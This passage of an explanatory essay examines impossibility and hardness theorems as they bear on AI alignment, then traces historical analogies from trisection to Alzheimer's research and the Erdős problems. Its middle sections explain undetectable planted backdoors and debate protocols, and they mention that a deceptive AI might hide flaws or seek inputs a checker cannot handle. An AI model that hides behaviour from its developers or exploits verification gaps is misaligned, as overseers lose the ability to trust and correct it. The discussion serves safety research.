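| Ben | 0 | 10 | 3 |
| Cara | 9 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 19 | 23 | 13 |

If the developer looks only at the order of each person's scores, the majority preferences form a cycle: two of the three people prefer the cautious answer to the blunt one, two prefer the blunt answer to a refusal, and two prefer a refusal to the cautious answer.

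Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. In *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023), Abhilash Mishra used Arrow's theorem to argue that no democratic voting procedure can align a model with everyone through this method. He recommended that developers disclose their voting rules and align models with specific groups of users instead of everyone.

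Peter Eckersley drew a different lesson from such theorems in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2018). He relied mostly on results about comparing the welfare of whole populations, where every ranking of outcomes conflicts with some strong moral intuition. He concluded that AI systems should not make high-stakes decisions by maximizing a single fixed objective, and suggested objectives that leave some comparisons uncertain or undecided. Elliott Thornley responds similarly to his own theorems about shutdownable agents, by proposing agents with incomplete preferences.

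Collecting more information avoids the impossibility and keeps most of Arrow's conditions. Arrow's rule uses only rankings, but the table also shows how strongly each person feels. Adding up the scores puts the blunt answer first, and the collective ranking doesn't go in a circle. This method works for any set of scores, respects unanimous preferences and has no dictator, and the collective order of two answers depends only on the scores of those two.

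But the totals are meaningful only if a 10 from Ann expresses the same strength of preference as a 10 from Cara. People might also exaggerate to get their way. Much of the human feedback data records only which of two answers someone preferred, so developers would have to estimate how strong each preference was. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) cites work by Ge and colleagues showing that standard ways of turning people's preferences into a reward function can violate basic consistency conditions.

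Many uses of AI don't need a collective ranking. A system that follows one person's instructions within the law doesn't have to determine what everyone together prefers, although people still have to write the law. Arrow's theorem also applies to elections, but countries still use them to make collective decisions.

### What behaviour doesn't reveal

A developer who wants an AI to serve just one person still has to find out what that person wants. One approach is to infer it from the person's behaviour. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved a limit on such inference in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018).

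Suppose Dana buys cigarettes every day. She may enjoy smoking and be acting sensibly on that preference, or she may want to quit but lack the willpower. An AI assistant working from the first explanation might order cigarettes for her, while one working from the second might help her avoid the shop.

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a reward function R, which represents what she wants, and a planner p, which represents how she turns wants into actions, including her mistakes. Her behaviour is p(R). An observer who sees only the behaviour cannot work backwards to a single pair, because very different ones fit:

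- a perfectly rational planner, with a reward for doing exactly what she does;
- a planner that ignores rewards and always produces this behaviour, with any reward at all; or
- the opposite of her true reward, with a planner that pursues the opposite of whatever reward it has.

Observing Dana in new situations doesn't help, because all these pairs predict the same behaviour everywhere. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't help either. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that some badly wrong pairs are about as simple as any pair that fits.

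The theorem covers methods that use only behaviour and simplicity, so it does not rule out a method that also makes an assumption about how people make mistakes. In one common model of such mistakes, Dana chooses tea over coffee with probability 1/(1 + e^(−βΔ)), where Δ is how much more she values tea and β is how reliably she chooses what she values. If she chooses tea 73% of the time, βΔ is about 1.

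This fits a mild preference for tea with reliable choices, or a strong preference with unreliable ones. If β is negative, it also fits someone who prefers coffee but tends to choose wrongly. Assuming that β is positive is enough to conclude that Dana prefers tea, and assuming that β is 1 also determines how strongly. Within this model, no number of additional choices between tea and coffee could replace either assumption.

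People make such assumptions about each other all the time. They usually believe someone who says she wants to quit smoking, and they take regret as a sign that an earlier choice was a mistake. A language model can learn from human writing how people make these judgements, but developers still have to decide whether to rely on them. A wrong assumption can be worse than none. For example, if Dana smokes only because she is addicted, an assistant that assumes a positive β will conclude from her purchases that she wants to smoke.

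### The claim that alignment is not solvable

Großmann, of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, draws the broadest conclusion from results like these, arguing that alignment is "not solvable" even when someone has specified exactly what an AI system should do. He cites Alfonseca and colleagues' theorem, proofs that checking neural networks can take an impractical amount of computation, and many failures of current monitoring and training methods.

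His paper's claim is narrower than its title suggests. He writes, "We do not argue that every alignment problem is unsolvable", and accepts that developers can achieve narrow, well-specified objectives under restricted conditions and that worst-case results don't rule this out. He considers it generally infeasible to guarantee that a complex system will meet its target under all the conditions it might encounter in open-ended use.

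The theorems are relevant to that formulation, though they still rule out only a general method of certification. The failures of current methods are only track-record evidence.

Großmann's argument about rare failures is harder to answer because it concerns an option that several of these theorems leave open, which is to accept a tiny error rate. Even a tiny rate may be too high for a system that people use very often. If a system fails once in a billion uses and people use it a billion times a day, there is a 63% chance of at least one failure each day. That rate would be tolerable for rude answers, but not for failures that could kill thousands of people. For those, developers need a far lower error rate or some way to limit the damage from a single failure.

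He also considers *Guaranteed Safe AI*, a proposal to combine a model of the world, a safety specification and a verifier to obtain quantitative guarantees. He replies that the guarantees would hold only if the model were accurate enough, which is hard to ensure in an open and changing environment. This is a serious practical objection, but no theorem in his paper shows that a good enough model is impossible for every use.

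The table lists what each theorem rules out and which related formulations it leaves open.

| Theorem | Formulation it rules out | Formulations it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus (Fischer and colleagues) | Always reaching agreement without randomness or time limits, when one computer may crash | Agreement with probability 1, or once messages arrive on time |
| Undecidability of harm (Alfonseca and colleagues, following Turing and Rice) | One algorithm that correctly identifies every harmful program | Proofs about a particular program, systems built from proven parts, filters on outputs, small error rates |
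| Finite rulebooks (Pérez-Acle) | Checkable evidence for every program that obeys a rule | Refusing programs that lack such evidence, or testing them for a limited running time |
| Persistence of safety (Gumbau Mezquita) | One algorithm that determines, for every program, whether a modification preserves its safety status | Allowing only modifications that come with a proof |
| Collective rankings (Arrow) | Combining any set of individual rankings into one while meeting all four conditions | Using the strength of preferences, serving one user or group, leaving some comparisons undecided |
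| Inferring preferences (Armstrong and Mindermann) | Identifying what someone wants from behaviour and simplicity alone | Inference that adds assumptions about how people make mistakes |

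## Does worst-case computational hardness make a safety problem intractable in practice?

Most of the theorems in the last section hold no matter how much computing power people have. Results about computational hardness are weaker, since they show only that every method is slow on some inputs. Researchers have proved such results about training neural networks, checking them and finding hidden flaws in them. Whether these results should discourage anyone depends mostly on which inputs are slow.

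### What an NP-hardness proof covers

A problem is *NP-hard* if it is at least as hard as the NP-complete problems, whether or not it is in NP itself. Researchers usually prove that a problem is NP-hard by translating a known NP-hard problem into it. For example, if they can rewrite every 3SAT puzzle as a question about delivery routes, a fast method for routes would also solve every 3SAT puzzle.

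The proof shows that, unless P equals NP, every fast method fails on some inputs. Those inputs may be rare, and a translated puzzle may look nothing like a real road map. The proof also concerns how the work grows with input size, not how long any particular input takes. The 1962 method for round trips is impractical for 60 addresses, but in 2006 David Applegate, William Cook and colleagues found a tour of 85,900 points on a computer chip and proved it was the shortest.

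Satisfiability, the general version of 3SAT, was the first problem proved NP-complete. Chip designers still routinely use satisfiability solvers to look for design errors, sometimes on formulas with millions of variables. The solver guesses a value for one variable and works out the consequences. When it reaches a contradiction, it records the combination of guesses that caused it and never tries that combination again. In formulas that describe real circuits, a few such records can rule out an enormous number of possibilities.

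The same solvers can fail on much smaller formulas. One family of formulas states that n + 1 pigeons fit into n holes with no two sharing a hole, such as 51 pigeons in 50 holes. This is obviously impossible, but Armin Haken proved in 1985 that the kind of reasoning these solvers use needs exponentially many steps to show it. Programmers have to add special techniques for such cases.

Training neural networks is also NP-hard in general. *Training a 3-Node Neural Network Is NP-Complete*, by Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest, proves that even for a network with only three neurons and any number of inputs, it is NP-complete to decide whether any setting of the weights fits a given set of examples perfectly. Developers now train networks with billions of weights because they don't have to solve that problem. They can use a network much larger than they need to fit the examples, they accept some errors,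 and their examples weren't constructed to encode a hard problem. Blum and Rivest described a case where switching to a more powerful network made training easier.

*Smoothed analysis* helps explain why some methods with terrible worst cases work well. Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng introduced it in 2001 to study the simplex method, a standard way of solving linear programs. The method is fast in practice, although other mathematicians had constructed linear programs on which it takes exponentially many steps. Spielman and Teng let an opponent choose the worst possible input x, then added a little random noise to its numbers. They measured the largest average running time that the opponent could still cause:

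max over x of E[T(x + σg)]

Here T is the running time, g is random noise and σ is its size. With no noise, this is the ordinary worst case. Spielman and Teng proved that for a version of the simplex method, this quantity grows only polynomially with the size of the program and 1/σ. The bad inputs are so isolated that a small random error in the data almost always avoids them. The result does not cover cases where an opponent controls the data exactly.

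Many useful problems are NP-hard, so learning that another one is NP-hard should change the estimated chance of solving it in practice very little. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 90% of the problems people can't solve in practice are NP-hard, and so are 70% of the problems they can. If a problem started with a 50% chance of being solvable in practice, a proof that it is NP-hard would lower that chance to 44%.

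### How much of a neural network can people check?

Network verification is the clearest test of this question in AI safety. A verifier takes a network, a range of inputs and a property, such as "no change of less than 1% in any pixel alters the label of this photograph". It must either prove the property or find an input that violates it.

Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that this is NP-complete for networks built from *ReLU* neurons, which pass on a positive number unchanged and replace a negative one with 0. They translated 3SAT into such networks. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, the condition "x or y or z" becomes

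1 − max(0, 1 − x − y − z)

which is 1 if at least one variable is true and 0 if none is. The network adds up these values for all the conditions, and further neurons detect inputs other than 0 and 1. Asking whether the total can equal the number of conditions is then the same as asking whether the puzzle has a solution.

Each ReLU neuron is either on or off. For any fixed on-off pattern, the question becomes a linear program. But 300 neurons have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ patterns, so nobody can try them all. Modern verifiers first calculate limits on the value each neuron can take within the given range of inputs. If the range is small, most neurons cannot switch, and the limits alone may prove the property. If they don't, the verifier splits the question in two, for example by treating one undecided neuron as on and then as off, and calculates tighter limits for each half.

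Verifiers compete every year on a common set of problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports that the winning program, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 properties in the main track (94%), proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples to 1,182. Nearly a third of the properties concern very small networks that classify sentences. Without those, the share is 91%. The runner-up, largely written by an AI coding agent over two months, settled 3,108.

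| What the networks do | Parameters | Properties settled by the winner |
|---|---|---|
| Warn aircraft of collisions (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| Encode random 3SAT puzzles | 100 to 35,000 | 100 of 100 |
| Label photographs (VGG16) | 138 million | 18 of 18 |
| Label small photographs (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million | 177 of 200 |
| Label small photographs (vision transformers) | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 of 200 |

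Some of the aircraft properties originally took days to check, and some runs never finished. The competition allowed 116 seconds per property. The 3SAT networks use a construction inspired by the one in the hardness proof, and four programs solved all of them. These 3SAT problems had at most 100 variables, which was too few for the exponential growth in running time to matter.

The small transformers were harder to check than a network about 2,000 times larger, so size alone doesn't determine the difficulty. Another program reported proofs of all 200 transformer properties. But the organizers marked ten of its other results as incorrect, and the transformer set contains almost no known counterexamples that would expose a false proof.

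The shares also depend on how people choose the problems. Researchers ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 properties of networks trained to be easy to verify, and it failed to settle 5% of them within 1,000 seconds. They then built a test of 60 properties, 30% of them taken from those failures, and the winner settled 63% of the full test.

These results show that NP-completeness does not make network verification hopeless, but they fall far short of proving that an AI system is safe. Most of the image properties concern small changes to one picture. Nobody can write "gives no dangerous advice" as a range of numbers. Today's leading language models are also far larger than VGG16.

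### Is checking a transformer even harder?

Language models are transformers, and problems about transformers can be much harder in the worst case than NP-complete problems. Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) proved in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* that deciding whether a transformer accepts any text at all is EXPSPACE-complete. A safety check can take the form of this problem, for example if "accepting" means producing a forbidden output. EXPSPACE-complete problems are among the hardest that a computer can solve with memory exponential in the size of the input. Unlike NP-hardness, EXPSPACE-completeness rules out a polynomial-time method without assuming that P and NP differ. Under standard assumptions, any method for solving the problem needs doubly exponential time in the worst case.

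The proof uses transformers that can count to 2^(2^N), although their size grows only polynomially with N. For N = 10, that number is about 10³⁰⁸. The shortest text that such a transformer accepts can be extremely long, so the result depends on allowing texts of any length. A real language model reads a limited amount of text at once. If the limit is a million words, anyone can check a proposed counterexample by running the model on it, so the question is back in NP. The question may still be far too hard to answer in practice, but not because of the EXPSPACE result.

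Researchers have little practical experience to compare with the theory. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) mentions only a few works on verifying transformers. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) avoids the general problem by checking narrow claims about small parts of a model, such as whether one part makes the same decisions as a short program on every input in a stated range. The researchers failed to find suitable parts in trained models, so they built models whose parts they could verify.

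### When the hard cases do come up

Cryptographers rely on hard problems, and they learned early that NP-hardness isn't enough. In 1978 Ralph Merkle and Martin Hellman published an encryption scheme based on the NP-hard problem of choosing numbers from a list that add up to a given total. Adi Shamir broke the basic version in 1982. To let the intended reader decode messages, the scheme had to use a special kind of instance, and those instances were easy. A secure code needs *average-case hardness*, meaning that an instance chosen at random in the prescribed way is almost always hard. Multiplying two large random primes seems to produce such instances, since nobody knows how to factor the result quickly on an ordinary computer.

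Average-case hardness would be much more serious for a safety method, because the method could not rely on hard cases being rare. *Adversarial Examples from Computational Constraints* (2018), by Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues, constructs a classification task for which an accurate classifier is easy to learn. There is also a classifier that resists small malicious changes to its input, and a modest number of examples contains enough information to find it. But a broad class of learning algorithms would need exponentially many steps to do so. If classifying photographs were hard in the same way, better data would not eliminate adversarial examples. The task was designed to be hard, however, and nobody has shown that photographs are like it. The repeated failure of defences against adversarial examples is consistent with this explanation and with several others.

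An adversary can also seek out hard cases deliberately. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues considered a company that pays an outside firm to train a model. They proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that a dishonest firm could deliver a model with a backdoor, a hidden way to change its decisions, and that no efficient test of the model's behaviour would distinguish it from a model without one. For some types of model, this holds even if the tester has full access to the weights. A verifier that works on 94% of ordinary problems doesn't protect against such a firm, because the firm will choose a problem on which the verifier fails.

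But the theorem is about detecting a backdoor, and the company only needs to stop it from working. In 2024 Goldwasser and other colleagues showed that, for some simple tasks, people can remove or weaken a backdoor without detecting it. The company could also supervise the training. The original result assumes that a person plants the backdoor on purpose, so it doesn't show that ordinary training would produce one. Still, an AI system trying to hide something from its developers would be in a position like the dishonest firm's, and the developers shouldn't assume that what it hid would be easy to find.

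### Claims that AI or its safety is intractable

Iris van Rooij and colleagues argued in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024) that learning from data cannot feasibly produce human-like AI. They considered a learner that receives examples of situations and human behaviour and must produce a program of limited size. The program only has to behave in a human-like way slightly more often than random guessing would. They proved that even this task is intractable if certain widely believed conjectures hold.

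Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found a gap between the claim and the proof. The claim is about examples of human behaviour, while the proof lets the examples come from any distribution a computer can sample efficiently. Some of those distributions are hard to learn, but human behaviour may not be one of them. To repair the proof, someone would have to define "human-like" precisely and show that the regularities in human behaviour don't help the learner. Guerzhoy does not claim to prove the opposite.

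The low standard of success makes the theorem stronger, but it also makes it less plausible that the theorem applies to people. Language models predict what people write next far better than chance, so at least some human behaviour is learnable.

Yao (2025) makes a similar argument about safety in *The Alignment Trap*. One of his five claimed barriers is that verifying an AI system's safety is coNP-complete, even with some tolerance for error. For a question in the class coNP, a computer can quickly check a proof that the answer is "no", and here that proof would be an input that causes a catastrophe. Yao explicitly assumes that a system is safe only if no such input exists, so this is a worst-case result.

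His paper defines *ε-robust safety* to mean that no input, and no slightly altered version of an input, leads to a catastrophe. An altered input is itself an input, so the definition still requires safety on every input, with no tolerance for error.

A practical tolerance would allow a system to fail on a small share of inputs, a measure Yao also defines. Calculating the exact share may be very hard, but people can estimate it by sampling. If a system passes n random tests without a failure, they can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. This works only if the tests resemble the inputs the system will receive and nobody is searching for inputs that make it fail.

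Yao's better argument is that society will tolerate fewer errors as systems become more dangerous. Showing a failure rate below one in a billion would take about three billion tests. That can be a serious practical obstacle, but it comes from the rarity of the failures and would remain even if P equalled NP.

### How a debater can win without finding the flaw

Researchers working on AI debate responded to a hardness obstacle by changing the formulation. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way to train AI systems on questions too difficult for people to judge directly. One AI answers a question and breaks its argument into smaller claims. A second AI picks a claim to dispute, the first breaks that claim down further, and they continue until the disputed claim is simple enough for a person to judge. If the answer is wrong, at least one of the smaller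 claims must be wrong, and the second AI should lead the judge to it.

In 2020, Beth Barnes described a way debate fails, which participants in debate experiments had run into. Suppose Alice claims that a huge number is prime, when it is really the product of two large primes. She divides the possible factors up to its square root into ten ranges and claims that none contains a factor. Her opponent, Bob, can quickly test whether the number is prime, so he knows that one of the ten claims is false, but he would have to factor the number to find out which. This is called an *obfuscated argument*, because both sides know it contains a flaw but neither can find it.

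*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes Bob's task. He now estimates how likely each claim is to be true instead of choosing one to attack. In the example, he can say that exactly one of the ten claims is false and that each is 90% likely to be true. Alice must then pick a claim and say whether his probability is too high or too low. She earns a reward only if she is right, and its size depends on how far off he was. She cannot locate the flaw any better than he can, so she earns little. If she divides the chosen range into ten again, Bob's error shrinks from about 10 percentage points to 1.

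Factoring is as hard as before, but Bob no longer has to do it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, with not much more computation than Alice uses, he can always find probabilities good enough to keep a dishonest Alice from earning much on average. But his work grows exponentially with the number of claims in each step, so she may present only a few at a time.

The protocol needs an assumption to be useful. Suppose the number really is prime and Alice makes the same argument honestly. Bob can give the same probabilities as before, and she again gains very little by disputing any one of them. The judge cannot distinguish the honest argument from the dishonest one, so the protocol rejects both. To win, an honest Alice must know the answers to her smaller claims, and her argument must be *stable*. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each smaller claim has probability at most ε of being wrong,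 the conclusion has probability at most ρε of changing.

The argument about the ten ranges has a ρ of 10, because one error anywhere overturns it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues contrast this with the claim that most studies support a drug, in a case where two thirds of them do. A quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to change that conclusion, so its ρ is 4. The number of debates needed before the AI gets a useful training signal grows roughly as ρ to the power of the number of rounds. With six rounds, that is about 4,000 debates for the drug claim and a million for the ten ranges.

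An honest Bob can still defeat a false argument that isn't stable. So the protocol fails by rejecting true answers, which is safer than accepting false ones. Its guarantees hold on average over many questions, so the judge may still get individual ones wrong. Nobody knows how many important questions have stable arguments. Mathematical proofs are often unstable, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that a computer could check those separately.

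The first version of the paper had an error in its main theorem, caused by its definition of stability. The 2026 revision corrects the error.

### Questions to ask about a hardness result

Before a funder counts a hardness result against a line of research, somebody should ask:

- **Which inputs are hard?** If the proof provides only translated puzzles, the next step is to try existing methods on realistic cases. If almost every input from a realistic source is hard, the result deserves much more weight.
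- **Who chooses the inputs?** An engineer can redesign a system that is difficult to check. An attacker will look for the cases that the checker cannot handle, and a deceptive AI system might do the same.
- **At what size does the difficulty begin?** An exponential method may be fast enough for a small controller and useless for a language model.
- **Does an approximate answer help?** It often does, but not always. Håstad's theorem on 3SAT shows that even coming slightly closer to a perfect solution can be as hard as finding one.
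- **What does the proof assume?** The belief that P and NP differ is much safer than an assumption that human behaviour resembles an arbitrary distribution.
- **Does the safety method need this problem solved at all?** Bob could win without factoring the number, and a company may be able to disable a backdoor that it cannot find.

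## How have long-unsolved problems in other fields turned out?

Mathematicians, cryptographers and doctors have worked on stalled problems for much longer than alignment researchers have, and for some of those problems we now know why the early attempts failed. The ancient geometers who tried to trisect the angle with a compass and straightedge were looking for a method that doesn't exist. Some of the mathematical problems that AI systems have solved since 2025 were open mainly because hardly anyone had tried them.

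### Trisecting an angle

Greek geometers wanted to divide any angle into three equal parts with a compass and an unmarked ruler. Dividing an angle in two this way is easy, but for over two thousand years nobody found a method for dividing every angle in three. In 1837 the French mathematician Pierre Wantzel proved that no such method exists.

His proof turns the drawing into algebra. Suppose we start with two points one unit apart. A ruler draws straight lines and a compass draws circles, and to find where two of these cross we never have to solve anything harder than a quadratic equation. So we can reach every length that we can construct by starting from 1 and adding, subtracting, multiplying, dividing and taking square roots. The simplest equation with whole-number coefficients that such a length satisfies always has degree 1, 2, 4, 8 or another power of 2. To trisect an angle of 60°,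 we would have to construct the cosine of 20°, which satisfies

8x³ − 6x − 1 = 0

No fraction solves this equation, so it doesn't split into simpler ones. Its degree is 3, which is not a power of 2, so the construction is impossible.

The Paris Academy of Sciences stopped examining proposed trisections in 1775, more than sixty years before anyone proved trisection impossible. Its members were right, though their only evidence was the record of failed attempts and the many bad submissions they had received.

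Wantzel's theorem is also narrower than "nobody can trisect an angle". Some angles, such as 90°, are easy. The Greeks could trisect any angle by sliding a ruler with two marks on it until the marks lined up with parts of the drawing. Even the permitted tools can trisect any angle as closely as anyone likes, because ¼ + 1/16 + 1/64 + … approaches ⅓, and repeated halving produces every term. For an angle of 60°, five terms come within 0.02° of the right answer, so making a 20° angle was never an intractable problem for a carpenter.

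### What *Perceptrons* proved and what readers remembered

In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed the perceptron, an early neural network that learns to sort inputs into two classes. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert analysed it mathematically in their 1969 book *Perceptrons*. In the version they studied, many fixed detectors each respond to some of the points in a picture. A single unit multiplies each detector's output by a weight, adds the results and outputs "yes" if the total exceeds a threshold. Learning changes only the weights.

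The best-known limitation is that a unit with two inputs, each 0 or 1, cannot detect when exactly one of them is 1. The unit outputs 1 when the weighted sum of its inputs is greater than a threshold t, and 0 otherwise. The output must be 0 when both inputs are 0, so t must be at least 0. The output must be 1 when either input alone is 1, so the weights w₁ and w₂ must each be greater than t. Since t is at least 0, w₁ + w₂ is also greater than t, and the unit wrongly outputs 1 when both inputs are 1.

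Minsky and Papert proved more general results of this kind. For example, a perceptron can determine whether a picture has an odd number of black points only if at least one detector receives input from the whole picture.

Adding a layer lets a perceptron detect when exactly one of two inputs is 1, which a single layer cannot do. One inner unit turns on if at least one input is 1, another turns on if both are, and the output unit turns on only when the first is on and the second is off. Researchers knew this in 1969 but lacked a good way to train the inner units. Minsky and Papert had not proved that nobody would find one. They expected the extension to more layers to be "sterile", but called this an intuitive judgement and said checking it was an important research problem.

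Many readers believed the book had shown that neural networks in general were a dead end. This helped discourage the main American funding agencies from supporting such research. Some people continued, and in 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularized backpropagation, a method for calculating how a small change to any weight in any layer would affect the network's error. Others had worked out versions of it in the 1970s. Computers in 1969 were also far too slow to train today's networks, so nobody can say how long the misreading delayed progress.

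The theorems are still true. The book says which systems they cover and that its claims about other systems were a guess, so a funder could have checked.

### A weaker kind of obfuscation

A software company may want to give customers a program without showing them how it works. Obfuscation rewrites the code so that it produces the same results but reveals as little as possible. The strictest version, *virtual black-box* obfuscation, must hide everything except what people could learn by running the program on inputs of their choice.

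In 2001 Boaz Barak and colleagues proved that no method can obfuscate every program, in the sense of scrambling its code so that it reveals nothing more than running the program would. Their proof uses two long random passwords, α and β. Program C outputs β if someone enters α, and 0 otherwise. Program D takes another program as its input, runs it on α, and outputs 1 if the answer is β. People who can only run C will almost certainly never guess α, so to them C looks like a program that always outputs 0. But anyone who has C's code, however scrambled, can feed it to D and get a 1. Barak and colleagues then combined C and D into a single program that nobody can obfuscate.

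They also suggested a weaker goal, *indistinguishability obfuscation*. If two programs of the same length always give the same outputs, nobody should be able to efficiently tell which one an obfuscated version came from. For example, one program might compute a² − b² and the other (a + b)(a − b). The password trick doesn't show that this goal is impossible. An unconditional proof of impossibility would also have to show that P and NP differ, because if they were equal, a computer could quickly replace all equivalent programs with the same shortest version.

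In 2013, Sanjam Garg and colleagues proposed the first serious candidate for indistinguishability obfuscation, a limited way to hide how a program works. Amit Sahai and Brent Waters showed that even this limited version was surprisingly useful. They used it to build deniable encryption, which lets a sender plausibly claim to have sent a different message.

The early candidates relied on *multilinear maps*, which were supposed to let people add and multiply hidden numbers and check whether the result is zero, without learning anything else. But the check revealed other information. Brice Minaud and Pierre-Alain Fouque broke a repaired version of one map in 2015, and Eric Miles, Sahai and Mark Zhandry attacked obfuscators based on another in 2016. In 2017 Huijia Lin and Stefano Tessaro proposed a design that used only bilinear maps, which allow a single multiplication and which cryptographers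 understand much better. The design also needed an unusual generator of random-looking bits, which Alex Lombardi and Vinod Vaikuntanathan broke the same year.

Three years later Aayush Jain, Lin and Sahai succeeded. The construction in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions* (2020) is secure if four assumptions hold, all about problems that cryptographers had studied for other reasons. Although it is much too slow for ordinary use and a large quantum computer would break one of the assumptions, its security no longer depends on a new component that might soon be broken.

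In 2016 researchers had reason to look for a design without multilinear maps, though no guarantee of success. A series of candidates had been broken, but the attacks were mostly on the multilinear maps they shared, and researchers kept finding designs that needed fewer multiplications of hidden numbers. The theorem that a pessimist could have cited concerned a different formulation.

### Alzheimer's disease and amyloid

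The brains of people with Alzheimer's disease contain clumps of a protein called amyloid-beta. According to the amyloid hypothesis, its build-up starts the process that destroys memory, so removing it should help. Genetic evidence gave researchers good reason to pursue this idea. Some rare inherited mutations that increase harmful forms of amyloid cause the disease in middle age, and a mutation found in Iceland that reduces amyloid production seems to protect against it.

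For many years, drug companies repeatedly tested amyloid drugs for Alzheimer's with very little success. Jeffrey Cummings and colleagues counted 413 trials of Alzheimer's drugs of all kinds between 2002 and 2012, covering 244 compounds. Regulators approved one compound, which was not an amyloid drug, so the failure rate was 99.6%.

Two antibodies that remove amyloid finally slowed Alzheimer's disease in large trials published in 2023. Both trials measured decline on an 18-point scale of memory and everyday abilities.

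| | Lecanemab, 18 months | Donanemab, 76 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,795 | 1,736 |
| Average worsening with placebo | 1.66 points | 2.42 points |
| Average worsening with the drug | 1.21 points | 1.72 points |
| Difference | 0.45 points (27%) | 0.70 points (29%) |
| Brain swelling on scans, drug and placebo | 13% and 2% | 24% and 2% |

If patients decline at a steady rate, those on lecanemab had declined about as much after 18 months as the placebo group had after 13. Some researchers consider that benefit worthwhile. Others point out that doctors may not notice a change of less than about one point in a patient.

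Cochrane, an organization that reviews medical evidence, reached a pessimistic conclusion about Alzheimer's drugs that target amyloid in April 2026. Its reviewers combined the results of 17 trials, which had 20,342 participants in total, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Amyloid-targeting Alzheimer’s drugs ‘probably’ not effective* (2026). They judged the drugs' effect on cognition trivial and their effect on everyday abilities small at best, and recommended that future research focus on other mechanisms.

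The review drew sharp criticism (*Cochrane Review of Anti-Amyloid Alzheimer's Drug Trials Draws Sharp Criticism From Field*, Applied Clinical Trials, 2026). Of its 17 trials, 15 involved drugs that had failed or that companies had withdrawn. Averaging those results with the results for the two successful drugs makes sense only if all the trials tested the same idea about equally well, and they didn't. Solanezumab, one of the earlier antibodies, barely reduced amyloid clumps, so its failure is weak evidence about what happens when a drug clears them.

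Lecanemab is a much better test, because it cleared most of the amyloid and patients still got worse. This suggests that amyloid contributes to the disease, but removing it after symptoms appear isn't enough. It may be too late by then, or other processes may matter more. Trials that start treatment before symptoms appear can help separate these explanations. Clinical Services Journal's *Anti-amyloid Alzheimer’s drugs show no clinically meaningful effect, Cochrane review finds* (2026) quotes a response calling the drugs a valid avenue but "not a silver bullet", with patients expected to need a combination of treatments.

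The seven antibodies in the review all share one assumption about what to remove, so even if every one had failed, that would have been weak evidence that Alzheimer's disease is untreatable. Critics have long complained that the hypothesis drew money and talent away from its rivals. If they are right, those rivals have had fewer serious tests than the long list of failed trials suggests.

### Problems that few people had tried

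The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed problems throughout his life, sometimes with a cash prize. In 2023 the British mathematician Thomas Bloom began collecting them on a website. By September 2026 it listed 1,217 problems, of which 652 were unsolved, according to *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress.

Many of the "open" problems had no real record of failure, because the label often meant only that a mathematician had searched for a published solution and not found one. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten of them. Bloom called the claim "a dramatic misrepresentation" because the model had found existing papers that he didn't know about (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Scientific American later reported that AI tools had helped to reclassify about 100 problems as solved, mostly by searching the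 literature.

On Christmas morning, two young enthusiasts, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, thought they had the first new solution to an Erdős problem by an AI. Within hours, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the question himself in 1977. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reports that in early January they used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve problem 728, for which nobody could find an earlier proof. The model made little progress if they told it that the answer was unknown, so they worded their prompts to make the problem seem easier than it was.

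Even the new solutions were often modest. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes the January solutions as low-hanging fruit. Problem 728 was open but minor and was solved with known methods, and problem 397 turned out to be a question from a 2012 Chinese selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad. Terence Tao, who keeps a public record of AI work on the collection, has said that it contains a long tail of easier problems that have been little explored. These problems had been open for decades but had received almost no effort, so under Cotton-Barratt's model of effort and difficulty, their age was no evidence that they were hard.

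This explanation doesn't fit all of these problems. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, a famous claim from 1946 about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Many people had worked on it. Mathematicians generally believed the conjecture, so those who tried to prove it were trying to prove something false. The model found a counterexample using tools from algebraic number theory that nobody had successfully applied to the problem.

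Epoch AI then set a harder test with Bloom, who chose 68 open problems for their interest and apparent difficulty. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, gave five AI models one attempt at each problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. The models had to write a proof or disproof that a computer could check. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, and the other four models solved none. With larger budgets and repeated attempts, Astra solved three more, including a question Erdős asked in 1931. It made another 172 attempts on 56 of the remaining problems and solved none of them.

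The 172 failed attempts all came from one model, Astra, and were mainly evidence about what that model could do, rather than what AI in general could do at the time. On October 6, OpenAI released more than 700 papers written by an AI model that it had not made public. By October 29, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) counted 17 of the 68 problems as solved by anyone, many of them in that release. Astra had failed at least once on 12 of those 17, and Epoch had published its failures less than two months earlier.

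### The problems that nobody remembers

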